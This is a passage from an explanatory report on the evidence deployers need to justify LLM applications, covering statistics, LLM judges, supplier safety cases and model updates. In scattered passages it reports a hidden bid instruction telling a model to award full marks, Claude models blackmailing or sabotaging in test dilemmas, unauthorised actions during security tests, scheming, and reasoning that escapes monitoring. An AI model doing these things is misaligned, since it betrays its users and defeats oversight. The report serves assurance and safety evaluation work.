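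The same error can also recur wherever the model is used. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) summarises work by Kleinberg and Raghavan showing that when many institutions use one model, its errors coincide and the benefit of having several decision-makers disappears. Suppose a sound but unconventional firm bids to ten agencies, each with a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting it. If the agencies err independently, the chance that all ten reject the firm is about one in ten million. If all ten rely on one model, and there is a 20% chance that it is biased against such firms and rejects them everywhere, the chance is one in five. The average error rate is 20% in both cases, so a comparison within a single agency would find no difference. Real agencies would fall between these cases because they use different instructions and keep some human reviewers.

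Reviewers can stop judging independently without any change in the paperwork. In the CSIRO test, the human and GPT-4o scored separately, but in use GPT-4o's assessment assists the official, who may drift towards its score after reading it, as the clinician in the NHS medication study apparently did. In the workflow that Chen and colleagues describe, a third person steps in when the two scores differ by, say, a full point, so this drift could also keep the third person from being called in. *The Competence Shadow* (2026) similarly points out that a hazard analysis an engineer merely accepted from an AI can look identical to one an engineer thought through. CSIRO's document-review tool, described in *DOCUEVAL* (Zhang, Lu and Zhu, 2025), addresses this by making reviewers finish their evaluation before they can see the AI's. A tender office could adopt the same rule, though it would save less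 time than it hoped.

A comparison of scores also leaves out appeals. Where a losing bidder can challenge a decision, two officials can each explain and defend their scores, but an official paired with GPT-4o can do so only for her own. The model's written reasons are also generated text and may not describe what produced its score, and the supplier may have withdrawn that version by the time of the appeal. The office should at least keep the documents, instructions, model version and output for every bid. The person who hears the appeal should not rely on the same model, because it may repeat the error.

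Some hazards have no counterpart in the old process. For example, a bidder could hide an instruction in a document telling the model to award full marks, which would be unlikely to work on an official. The comparison can reveal this hazard only if the test set contains such bids.

### Evidence that goes beyond agreement

Although a tender has no single correct score, parts of it have right answers. Testers can plant a price that doesn't add up, remove a compulsory certificate, or add a claim of experience that the bid's own annex contradicts. They can also submit the same bid under the names of a large firm and a small one, and include a bid with hidden instructions. The human pairs and the mixed pairs should then review these tenders as they would in real use, with the official in each mixed pair reading GPT-4o's assessment at the usual point. The office can compare the quality of the two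 arrangements directly by counting the planted errors each one misses. If neither notices anything, the office also learns that its baseline is weak.

For questions that remain matters of judgement, a panel of experienced evaluators can spend longer than usual on a sample of bids, without knowing which arrangement produced which score. Chen and colleagues consider such panels reliable but too expensive for every case, and would reserve expert checks for high-risk cases where the human and the AI disagree. Checking only those cases would miss errors that the human and the AI share, so the sample should also include bids on which they agreed. Where the experts disagree, the office should record the range of defensible scores and check whether either arrangement's scores often fall outside it.

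Appeal outcomes provide evidence from real tenders. A successful appeal can identify a mistake, and a reader can trace whether the official, GPT-4o or both made it. But bidders appeal only if they lose, suspect an error and have the resources to appeal, so appeals might fall because decisions have improved or because the reasons given for them have become less informative. The office can also track how well the winning suppliers perform, though this will take years and cannot show how the rejected suppliers would have performed.

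## How much evidence is enough

A tender office that plants errors in test bids still has to decide how many bids to test and how many missed errors to accept. It should set the limit on missed errors, called the acceptance criterion, before the test, because people who have already seen an error rate of 4% can easily persuade themselves that 5% is tolerable.

### Setting the criterion

The criterion depends on how severe an error is, how often the application has the chance to make one, whether anyone can undo it, and how many errors later checks catch. A deployer can combine these roughly as follows:

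highest acceptable error rate = harmful errors tolerated per year / (uses per year × share of errors that get past later checks).

As an invented example, suppose a hospital produces 50,000 notes a year with an AI scribe and will tolerate at most five wrong doses a year in signed notes. If doctors catch 80% of the wrong doses in the drafts, the scribe may get a dose wrong in at most 1 draft in 2,000. If they catch only 25%, the limit is 1 in 7,500.

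The more severe an error is, the fewer the hospital tolerates. It might accept 500 misspelt names a year but only five wrong doses. It can tolerate more errors if they can be reversed, since a wrong dose that a pharmacist corrects before the patient takes it does no harm. But if the hospital has already counted the pharmacist as a later check, it must not also use the pharmacist as a reason to tolerate more errors.

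Aviation regulators also base their limit on exposure. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, explain that a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing must be so unlikely that nobody expects it during the operational life of all aircraft of one type. These aircraft make 100 million to a billion flights, averaging about 90 minutes each, so the failure rate can be no higher than about one in a billion per hour.

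### Thresholds, reasonable practicability and standards

A numerical threshold like the aviation limit is the easiest criterion to test against, but somebody has to justify the number. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose that decision-makers record what they do not understand. Their example is a decision at an invented robotics company that wants an AI agent to write its product code. The record lists the derivation of the top claim, a probability of 1 in 10,000, as understood "not at all", although the decision depends on it. The decision-maker then has to work out the derivation, justify relying on someone who understands it, or not decide.

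A threshold also gives a deployer no reason to improve an application that already meets it. British health and safety law instead requires employers to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable. An employer has to adopt a safety measure unless the money, time or trouble it takes is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Suppose a second person could check the medication lines in each note in 30 seconds. Checking 50,000 notes a year would take about 420 hours and cost roughly £25,000 at £60 an hour. If the check stops four wrong doses a year, preventing each one costs about £6,250. The hospital could hardly call that grossly disproportionate if a wrong dose can kill.

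The evidence for this kind of criterion is a record of the measures the deployer considered, with their costs and effects. For LLM applications, the record needs regular review, because a better model or a cheaper check may appear within months. A deployer can adopt every reasonable measure and still have a dangerous application, so the criterion also needs a threshold as an upper limit on risk.

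Compliance with a standard is the most convenient basis for judging whether the evidence is enough, because the deployer can follow a list of requirements. The standards for aircraft software, industrial control systems and cars require more rigorous work where a failure would be more serious. Long experience with similar systems gives regulators some reason to expect that this work leads to safe products, but LLM applications have no comparable record. The NHS standards require a hospital to manage hazards but set no error rate for an AI scribe. Compliance can therefore show that the hospital looked for hazards systematically, but the hospital still needs to decide what rate of wrong doses is acceptable and how to measure it.

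### Counting clean trials

Testers often report that an application completed all its trials without a failure. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of trials. If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper confidence bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%. For large n, the bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

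If the airport chatbot answers 400 representative questions without an allergen error, the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate is about 3/400, or 0.75%. To show at the same confidence level that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure. If they find one failure, they need about 47,000 trials in total, and if they find two, about 63,000.

Whether 1 in 10,000 is good enough depends on how much people use the application:

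| | Chatbot with a million conversations a day | Tool used 200 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Failures at a rate of 1 in 10,000 | 100 a day | One in 50 years |
| Rate that gives one failure a year | 1 in 365 million | 1 in 200 |
| Clean trials needed to show that rate | About 1.1 billion | About 600 |

The chatbot handles 30,000 conversations in about 43 minutes, but the small tool would need 150 years of ordinary use to provide as many trials. If a failure of the small tool can kill, its deployer may need a failure rate far below 1 in 200 and will have to create most of the test cases. The supplier also has to add up use across all its customers. If a thousand clinics each use the tool 200 times a year, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 means 20 failures a year, although most clinics will never see one.

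Testing alone cannot establish the aviation limit either. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that a billion hours of testing would take about 115,000 years. They say that, without other information, n hours without a failure give only about a 50% chance of another n without one. Aircraft engineers also have evidence from analysis of the design and verification of the software. If this evidence justifies 95% confidence that the system has no critical faults, n hours without a failure support a prediction of about 10n more. Regulators also initially need assurance only for the first few aircraft and months of operation, and can extend it as experience accumulates. With both arguments, about 10,000 hours of testing might be enough.

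An LLM deployer can rarely use the argument from prior confidence, because people keep finding faults in every model. That argument may apply to a conventional program around the model, such as a verified rule that blocks a second dose of methotrexate. More deployers can use the argument for gradual release. A hospital could start in one clinic, with a doctor rereading every note, then expand as the number of notes without errors grows.

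### Attackers and duplicate tests

The 3/n rule assumes that the trials resemble real use, and an attacker can deliberately break that assumption. Suppose a certain phrase always makes a chatbot reveal other customers' data, and ordinary users type it once in ten million conversations. The chatbot will almost certainly pass 30,000 random trials. If someone then posts the phrase online, a thousand people may use it the next day to get other customers' data.

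The strength of the evidence that an application resists attacks depends on how well people have searched for failures. The assurance case should record who searched, for how long, with what skills and tools, and how much they knew about the system. A critic can assess a claim such as "Four specialists with access to the system's instructions found no way to extract customer data in six weeks." The deployer can also test the search by planting weaknesses. If the specialists find only four out of ten planted weaknesses, their failure to find real ones is weak evidence that there are none.

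If two teams search for weaknesses separately, the overlap between their findings gives a rough estimate of how many remain. Suppose one team finds 12 weaknesses and the other finds 10, with six in common. The capture-recapture method, which ecologists use to estimate animal populations, gives a total of 12 × 10 / 6, or 20. The teams have found 16 between them, so about four remain. This estimate is probably too low, because weaknesses that are hard for one team to find are usually hard for the other too.

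Ordinary tests can also mislead when they resemble each other. Suppose a developer produces 30,000 questions by writing 300 and having an LLM reword each one 100 times. If all versions of a question succeed or fail together, the developer has only 300 independent trials, and the upper bound is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000. For partial dependence, survey statisticians use the approximation

effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

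where m is the number of versions of each question and ρ is the correlation between their results. Even with ρ = 0.1, the 30,000 tests are worth only about 2,750, and the bound is about 1 in 900. If every test passed, the results cannot reveal ρ, so the developer has to justify an assumed value.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports a study in which an LLM judge compared 65,704 pairs of review comments on 82 scientific papers. Pairs from the same paper may resemble each other, so the researchers calculated the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole papers instead of individual pairs. A tester with several questions from each template could resample whole templates in the same way, provided that the application failed some of the questions.

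Repeating a test until the application passes also weakens the evidence. An application that fails on average once in 10,000 uses has a 5% chance of passing 30,000 trials without a failure. If the developer makes changes that have no effect and runs a fresh test each time, the chance of at least one pass reaches 51% after 14 attempts. The case should therefore report every run, including the failed ones.

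### Correcting for a judge's errors

People can rarely check 30,000 outputs by hand, so an LLM judge often does the counting. Its errors bias the result. The judge's sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and its specificity is the share of good outputs that it passes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. For failures, it is

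true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a judge flags 10% of outputs and has a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 98%. The corrected failure rate is (0.10 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.50 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.08 / 0.48, or about 17%. At that rate, about 167 of 1,000 outputs are failures. The judge flags half of these, or about 83, and wrongly flags 2% of the 833 good outputs, or about 17, for a total of 100 flags, which is the 10% observed.

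The deployer has to measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity on outputs that people have labelled, which adds uncertainty. If people labelled 100 failures and 100 good outputs, the interval that Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend runs from about 8% to 22%, even if the judge then assessed 10,000 outputs. More human labels would narrow the interval, but having the judge assess more outputs would hardly change it. Lee, Zeng and colleagues provide a method for deciding how many failures and how many good outputs to label.

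*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is little better than chance, because the denominator is then small. For the judge that flagged 42% of clinical notes with a missing fact and 32% of complete ones, the denominator is 0.10 (0.42 − 0.32), so a one-percentage-point change in the observed rate moves the corrected rate by ten points.

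When failures are rare, most of the outputs a judge flags can be false alarms. A judge with 98% specificity wrongly flags about 200 of 10,000 good outputs. If only one in 10,000 outputs is a real failure, people have to read everything the judge flags to find it, and they still won't see it if the judge missed it. If a judge with 50% sensitivity flags nothing in n trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 6/n instead of 3/n, so the testers need 60,000 trials to show a rate below 1 in 10,000.

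An automated check may find no failures because the check itself does not work. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. The automated pass/fail check flagged none of 100 test conversations. The 3/n rule would give a failure rate of at most 3%, but human reviewers found 23 distinct defects in the same conversations. The correction cannot help here, because with a sensitivity of zero and a specificity of 100% it becomes 0/0.

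The LLM judge had detected many such problems. In a set of 220 conversations, it wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, and 114 of these notes concerned order confirmations or the contents of the cart. But its scoring form had no category for such defects, so it scored 113 of the 114 under "brand voice". The gate also did not use the judge's scores. It responded only to technical failures, such as a missing reply, and to a few fixed checks. Zhang and colleagues work for the company that built the agent, and their figures apply to one product. Another deployer could find out whether its own gate has the same fault by planting defects.

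### CARE: choosing the risk before the threshold

A judge can also help a human reviewer by flagging the sentences most likely to be wrong. The deployer must then decide how suspicious a sentence has to look before the software flags it. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) derives this threshold from a chosen level of risk. Its method adds separate flags to medical summaries for hallucinations and for important facts that the summary omits.

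GPT-5 first labeled the sentences in a set of calibration documents, recording which summary sentences the source supported and which important source sentences the summary left out. GPT-5-mini, a cheaper model, then scored the same sentences, as it would in everyday use. CARE compares the scores with the labels to calculate how many real errors each possible setting would miss.

For hallucinations, CARE chooses the setting with the fewest flags that satisfies

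(calibration documents with an unflagged hallucination + 1) / (calibration documents + 1) ≤ chosen risk.

With 350 calibration documents and a chosen risk of 15%, at most 51 may contain a hallucination that the software did not flag. The method adds 1 to both counts to allow for the next, unseen document, and 52 out of 351 is just under 15%. The method guarantees that, on average over calibration sets, a new document has at most a 15% chance of containing an unflagged hallucination.

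CARE needs two settings to flag omissions, because a source sentence counts as an omission only if it is both important and missing from the summary. It tests pairs of settings in an order fixed beforehand, generally from the most cautious to the least, and stops at the first pair that fails a statistical test. It then uses the passing pair that gives the clinician the least to read. This gives 95% confidence that CARE fails to flag, on average, at most 15% of a document's omissions. At least 19 calibration documents are needed, by the same calculation as for clean trials (0.85¹⁹ is just below 0.05).

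Bedi and colleagues tested CARE on five collections, each with 100 random divisions into calibration and test documents:

| Source documents | Summaries with an unflagged hallucination | Summary sentences flagged | Omissions left unflagged | Source sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations | 12.2% | 13.7% | 5.7% | 29.3% |
| Hospital stays | 12.5% | 13.5% | 10.4% | 62.0% |
| Radiology reports | 5.7% | 24.4% | 2.0% | 26.4% |
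| Multi-note discharge records | 12.8% | 22.6% | 9.1% | 65.7% |
| Biomedical articles | 6.8% | 7.7% | 7.4% | 72.2% |

CARE met the 15% target everywhere, but for long documents the reader has to reread most of the source. Even then, between 56% and 94% of the long documents still had at least one unflagged omission, because the guarantee applies to the average share missed. A poor judge can also make meeting the target useless. With Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, as the judge, CARE controlled hallucinations by flagging every sentence.

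In a trial with three clinicians and 75 reviews, the clinicians alone highlighted 50.4% of the omissions. With CARE, the clinicians and the flags together covered 79.0%, and reviews took no longer. But the 79.0% includes every omission CARE flagged, whether or not the clinician acted on the flag. The clinicians' own detection rose only to 60.3%, which could be due to chance, and in an automated check, their edits corrected about as many omissions without CARE as with it. The flags therefore made more omissions visible to the clinicians, but the trial did not show that they improved the final summaries.

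The guarantee also depends on GPT-5's labels. Two clinicians labelled a small sample of the consultation summaries. The average share of omissions left unflagged was 6.7% by one clinician's labels, 21.0% by the other's and 3.3% by GPT-5's. The clinicians disagreed about what was important enough to include, so a hospital has to decide that before it can say what the 15% means.

CARE's guarantee also depends on new documents coming from the same population as the calibration documents. When the researchers calibrated CARE on short discharge records and tested it on long ones, 17.5% of summaries had an unflagged hallucination. In most other tests of this kind, the rate stayed within the target, but the guarantee did not apply. The guarantee does not cover each group of patients separately, so CARE could meet a 15% target overall and do much worse for patients who speak through an interpreter,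 for example. A hospital therefore needs to calibrate CARE on its own recent documents, check important groups separately and recalibrate when the documents change.

The researchers chose 15% as an example and do not recommend it for clinical use. They suggest a lower figure where missing content would do more harm, as in a medication plan at discharge, and a higher one where a later reader will check the source.

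### Confidence and unresolved doubts

An assurance case combines many results of this kind, and someone has to decide whether the whole is good enough. Assurance 2.0, the strict style of case that Bloomfield and Rushby developed, requires the argument to be indefeasible. This means the assessors have considered credible objections thoroughly enough to be confident that none remains that could change the decision. Doubts may remain if the assessors have identified them and judged them too minor to affect it. Developers can also use this standard to decide when to stop collecting evidence.

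Assurance 2.0 separates a claim about what someone measured from a claim about what the measurement means. For the airport chatbot, the measured claim is that it answered 400 questions without an allergen error. The useful claim is that it makes such an error on fewer than 0.75% of passengers' questions. Inferring the second claim from the first requires further claims that the test questions resemble passengers' questions, that they are independent, and that the checker recognises errors. The complaint that staff wrote the questions in full English sentences is a defeater for the claim of resemblance. More questions from the same staff would lower the calculated bound but wouldn't resolve the complaint.

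Developers may accept a defeater as a residual doubt only if they can show that the risk is negligible. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* adds a category for doubts about outside conditions that the developer cannot control, such as how people will use a system after its release. Monitoring is one way to manage these doubts. For example, the airport could accept a doubt about rare languages for a month if it reviews every conversation in those languages.

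Engineers disagree about whether to express confidence in a case as a number. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a simple count in which 9|10 means that the developers have resolved nine of ten defeaters. The remaining one may be trivial or may invalidate the case, and a team that barely looked for defeaters can report 2|2. *Assurance 2.0* therefore relates confidence to the severity of the defeaters as well as their number.

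Probabilities seem more precise than words, but critics such as Graydon and Holloway argue that the precision is false. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives an example for each side. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials understood the phrase "fair chance" differently, a misunderstanding that a number could have prevented. Before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on numerical risk estimates although engineers had serious concerns about the seals in cold weather.

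Confidence in the top claim also depends on how it is calculated. Bloomfield and Rushby once recommended multiplying the confidence in each supporting claim. With 20 independent claims at 95% each, this gives only 36% confidence in the top claim. A more cautious formula, which adds up the doubt in each supporting claim, gives zero. They no longer recommend either for general use, because the results are always very low and hardly reflect the argument. They now consider why a claim has several supporting claims. For example, if tests and static analysis both address the same fault, together they can justify more confidence than either alone.

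Even so, they treat these probabilities as subjective judgements and calculate them only after checking the logic and the defeaters. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022), they argued that confidence "cannot be reduced to a single attribute or measurement". They now consider numbers useful for comparing arguments and finding the claims that the conclusion depends on most.

The objections apply less to a number inside a claim. A hospital can test the claim that "the scribe gets a dose wrong in fewer than 1 in 2,000 notes", and a critic can try to refute it. But "we are 90% confident in the safety case" summarises the assessors' beliefs, and no test of the scribe could show that the figure should have been 70%. A single overall figure could also hide an open defeater. The clinic might be nearly certain that its mental-health assistant handles crises well but have almost no evidence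 about dependency, and an average would hide that gap. The clinic's assessors would do better to report their confidence in each claim separately, next to any open defeaters.

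## Using evidence from the model supplier or from another application

A deployer that needs 30,000 clean trials to support one claim has good reason to look for someone who has already run them. The model's supplier is the obvious candidate, because it tests the model far more than most customers could. Deployers usually infer that because the supplier tested the model and their application uses it, that part of their assurance case is complete. They reason the same way from other applications, for example when a hospital buys an AI scribe because it worked well at another hospital.

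The inference needs four premises:

- Same configuration: the supplier tested the version, instructions, settings and tools that the application uses.
- Similar users and inputs: the people and material in the test resemble those in the application.
- Same safeguards: the filters and human checks in the test are also present in the application.
- A suitable harm threshold: the supplier ruled out the harms that the deployer has to prevent, and not only much larger ones.

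Small configuration changes, such as giving an assistant its own name, as many companies do, can affect how a model behaves. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4 in a fictional scenario where it could sabotage cancer research. It misbehaved more often when the scenario gave it a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude. The researchers think that a model behaves worse when it departs from the character that its safety training gave it. The evidence comes from one scenario and a 2025 model, but a company that renames its assistant can't assume that the supplier's results still apply.

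Differences in inputs are easier to correct for if the supplier reports its results in enough detail. Suppose a supplier reports an overall error rate of 0.5%, with 0.2% on the English questions that formed 90% of its test and 3.2% on the rest. An airport that receives 60% of its questions in other languages should expect an error rate of 0.4 × 0.2% + 0.6 × 3.2%, or 2.0%. The airport can't make this correction if the supplier publishes only the overall figure. It also can't correct for languages that the supplier never tested.

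A supplier may test a model with fewer safeguards than the application has, or with more. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses four incidents in which Claude models took unauthorised actions on real computer systems during security tests. The models were deliberately running without their safeguards against cyberattacks. Such tests help to establish what a model might do in the worst case, but they provide no evidence of how well the safeguards work or how often they block a legitimate request. A supplier may also test its own chat product with filters that a customer who rents only the model doesn't get.

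Evidence from another hospital often fits better than the supplier's, because the product, the safeguards and the harms may all be the same. Results that depend on people transfer worst. If doctors at the first hospital sign notes within minutes and doctors at the second sign them in the evening, the rate of wrong doses in drafts may carry over, but the rate in signed notes probably won't.

### A robotics company borrows a safety case

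Barrett and colleagues tried out the inference on their fictional robotics company, RobotCorp, whose robots work beside people in places such as car factories. RobotCorp wants to use a coding agent built on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 model. Google DeepMind had published a real safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so RobotCorp's safety team considered using it as a component case. A component case is a supplier's assurance case for a part, which the deployer includes in its own case.

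The published case is about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Its argument is that a model would need both exceptional stealth and some awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm by scheming, and that tests show this model does not have both. RobotCorp could not rely on the case, for three reasons.

The claim covered only use inside Google, where Google DeepMind could make assumptions about whether oversight existed and how good it was. A customer acquires the model without that oversight. Barrett and colleagues therefore argue that the case, though presented as an argument about what the model cannot do, was really about the controls around it.

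The harm threshold was also far too high for RobotCorp. Google DeepMind's paper did not define "severe harm", so six outside reviewers, led by Barrett, defined it in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. RobotCorp's limit is a loss of $10 million, and it also counts a single death or more than one casualty as unacceptable. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a faulty software release, which is below the reviewers' financial threshold but more than 46 times RobotCorp's limit. Even a flawless argument that the system will not cause severe harm would therefore leave out most of the accidents that RobotCorp has to prevent.

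Finally, the case had unresolved defeaters, some of which Google DeepMind had itself identified. One, which RobotCorp's team rated as serious, was that tools, memory and accumulated context might give an agent abilities the tested model lacked. The outside reviewers could not tell whether the claim covered the model alone or the model with its tools, memory and guardrails. They also doubted the premise that severe harm requires exceptional stealth, because ordinary mistakes have caused enormous losses, as at Knight Capital.

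The published case may still serve its own purpose. The reviewers praise it as unusually explicit about its argument and weaknesses, though they could not establish whether Google DeepMind had used it for a deployment decision or meant it as research. It offered customers no assurance. RobotCorp's team responded by limiting the agent to product development and starting its own safety case. The decision changed from whether to deploy the agent to whether to fund more work on the new case. The team kept the borrowed argument as a supporting part of its own case but expected to remove it later. RobotCorp is a role-playing exercise with no test results of its own, so it can show which questions a customer has to ask but not how a real agent would perform.

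### Component cases and system cards

Suppliers in other industries also sell parts without knowing exactly how customers will use them. Barrett and colleagues point to three established ways of dealing with this:

- Cars: under ISO 26262, a supplier can develop a part for no particular car if it records its assumptions of use. The maker of a steering sensor might assume that the car's computer reads the sensor every ten milliseconds. The carmaker then has to check that its computer does.
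- Industrial control: under IEC 61508, a part comes with a safety manual. This typically describes what the part does, how it can fail, how often it fails and what maintenance it needs.
- Railways: under EN 50129, the supplier of signalling equipment lists safety application conditions that the railway must meet, such as a maximum time between inspections.

In all three industries, the supplier's evidence comes with conditions, so the customer can check whether it applies. Barrett and colleagues recommend that model suppliers do the same by stating the assumptions of use and the customer's obligations, describing known failures and their likelihood, and identifying the configuration that produced their test results.

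They report that developers of the most advanced models do not provide component cases. The nearest equivalent is a system card, which a developer publishes with a new model to describe the model's tests and known weaknesses. The table compares typical system cards with an invented component case for a model that drafts clinical notes.

| Content | Invented component case | Typical system card |
|---|---|---|
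| Configuration | Version 4.1, with the supplier's note-taking instructions and no tools | The model's name, with tests under various instructions and sometimes without safeguards |
| Assumptions of use | English consultations of up to 30 minutes, with two speakers | General information about suitable uses and limits |
| Customer's obligations | Compare every dose with the prescription | General advice, if any |
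| Failures | Confuses similar drug names, and omits short answers | Undesirable tendencies found in tests |
| Failure rate | At most one wrong dose in 1,000 drafts, with the test method | Scores on the developer's tests, which rarely match the customer's task |
| Changes | 90 days' notice, with both versions available meanwhile | A new card for a new model |

A hospital could see from the component case that the supplier's evidence does not cover its hour-long psychiatric assessments, whereas it would have to guess if it had only a system card.

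System cards are still useful for finding hazards and defeaters. Anthropic attributes the incidents in its security tests partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task, and notes that earlier system cards had described both. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) cites a more recent finding from the card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This finding is a defeater for any deployer's case that relies on reading a model's written reasoning to catch problems.

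A deployer should therefore assume that a failure found in the supplier's tests can happen in its own application until its own tests give reason to think otherwise. If the supplier's tests found no failure, the deployer still has to establish that they covered its context of use.

Model suppliers would find a component case harder to write than sensor makers do, because an LLM's errors depend heavily on the instructions, documents and tools it is used with. A supplier could probably give a reliable failure rate only for a narrow task in a fixed setup.

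A broader component case would need a different kind of argument. Barrett and colleagues think customers would benefit greatly from a genuine inability case, which makes no assumptions about oversight, but they expect such arguments to fail for the most capable models. They also know of no case that argues a model is safe in any setting because its goals are sound. For now, deployers therefore have to write most of the argument themselves.

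### Checking which model the customer receives

A component case is useful only if the customer receives the component that the supplier tested. A carmaker can check this by reading the part number on a sensor, but a customer who uses a model over the internet sees only its replies, which don't reliably show which version produced them.

*From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 120 studies of the security of rented models. Usually, the provider controls the model, the software that runs it and the interface, while the customer's developers control the instructions, documents and tools that they combine into each request. Sometimes the customer rents through a reseller that says its model comes from a particular company, and the customer normally cannot verify this.

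The review calls the missing property service integrity. Part of its definition is that, for every input x in the customer's workload,

D(S(x), M*(x)) ≤ ε.

Here M*(x) is the probability distribution over outputs that the contracted model would produce for x, and S(x) is the distribution for the system that actually answers. D measures the distance between the two, and ε is the largest distance allowed. A further condition is that the provider charges the published price.

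A customer usually can't run the contracted model independently, so it can only compare the service's replies with earlier ones. It could send the same 500 questions every week and look for changes. If the share of acceptable answers fell from 95% to 90%, chance would be an unlikely explanation. But if the rate of wrong doses doubled from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 1,000, the expected number in 500 answers would rise only from 0.25 to 0.5, which nobody would notice. The weekly test can therefore reveal large changes, but a steady result doesn't confirm that the service is unchanged.

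Cryptography or special hardware can provide stronger guarantees against a dishonest provider. However, Zhou and colleagues found that customers needed the provider's cooperation to adopt any such mechanism in their sample. They also compared seven groups of standards and laws with their own security goals, and none covered service integrity from the customer's side. Researchers have paid it little attention too. Service integrity, availability and cost, and accountability together account for 13.3% of the studies in their non-exhaustive sample, compared with 44.2% for whether models keep to their rules.

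A contract is often the simplest solution. A hospital can use it to require a fixed model version, notice of changes and a record of which version produced each note. The hospital can also pay for a private deployment, in which the model runs in an environment that the hospital controls or audits. Zhou and colleagues describe this arrangement as common in finance, healthcare and government.

### Does good behaviour carry over?

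A deployer may want to rely on the supplier's evidence that the model is honest or refuses to cause harm. Even if the evidence is for the right version of the model, it transfers only if the training that produced this behaviour also works in situations the supplier did not test.

Nearly all the safety training for Anthropic's Claude 4 models consisted of chats in which the model had no tools. According to Kutasov and colleagues, such training had been enough for models that people mostly used for chat. But Anthropic found that it failed to transfer when Claude 4 models acted as agents with tools. In fictional dilemmas, they sometimes resorted to blackmail or sabotage. A deployer who gives a model tools therefore cannot rely on evidence from chats.

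The researchers then tried different ways to correct Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22% of the test dilemmas. Training it on about 10,000 examples of good conduct in similar dilemmas reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also included reasoning about the ethics of the choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples brought it to about 1%. Training on conversations in which the model advised a user facing an ethical dilemma worked as well as the larger set and used one twenty-eighth as much text, although the conversations were much less like the test dilemmas. It also produced the best overall result on a separate, broader assessment of misbehaviour.

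These results make a supplier's test scores harder to rely on. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero after training on dilemmas similar to the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the broader methods. A customer who looked only at the blackmail test would have found little difference between them. Before relying on such a score, the deployer should ask whether the supplier trained the model on similar cases.

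Results from other experiments are also mixed. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents devised training methods to correct ten known failures, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test that the agents had not used, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But it was the training methods that carried over to the larger models, so a customer with a different model would still need results from that model.

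OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes a less successful attempt. OpenAI trained one copy of a model on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave well, and another on documents about systems that behave badly. The copies differed as expected on multiple-choice questions similar to the documents. They did not differ consistently in realistic chats, and on tasks for agents neither differed significantly overall from a copy trained without such documents. OpenAI deliberately left out other safety training and tried only one collection of documents, so the result does not contradict the successes at Anthropic.

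Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with the same final training can adopt different values, depending on the documents they learned from earlier. A supplier's statement that it used the same safety training for its new model is therefore weak evidence that the new model will behave like the old one.

In December 2026 Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some training transfers widely, since Lindsey describes only what often happens. Kutasov and colleagues also caution that their tests cover a limited set of situations and cannot rule out harmful behaviour elsewhere. Customers rarely know enough about a model's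 training to predict whether it will transfer to their application. They can use the supplier's evidence to choose a model and decide what to test, but they need their own tests for any behaviour that the application's safety depends on.

### Keeping the case current

Evidence can stop applying when the application changes. RobotCorp's top claim covers three months and refers to a specific model version, the software around it and its permissions. If any of these changes, for example from Gemini 2.5 to 2.6, the agent is not allowed to add code to the product until it passes new tests. Barrett and colleagues note that ISO 26262 and UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, have similar requirements for when a system changes. RobotCorp also counts harm over the lifetime of its products, so it must keep a record of which version wrote which code long after it has replaced the agent.

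Google DeepMind's safety case did not explain how long it would remain valid. Under the approach in the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card, if a model stays below an alert threshold, the company assumes that models developed before the next regular test will too. Barrett's review team objected that the argument relies on models lacking certain abilities, some of which developers are trying to improve because they make the product more useful. The team recommends that the case specify what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

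A model update does not make all the evidence in a case worthless. Suppose the supplier of the hospital's AI scribe replaces the LLM and changes nothing else:

| Evidence | After the update |
|---|---|
| The limit of five wrong doses a year in signed notes | Keep it, since it depends on the harm and not on the model |
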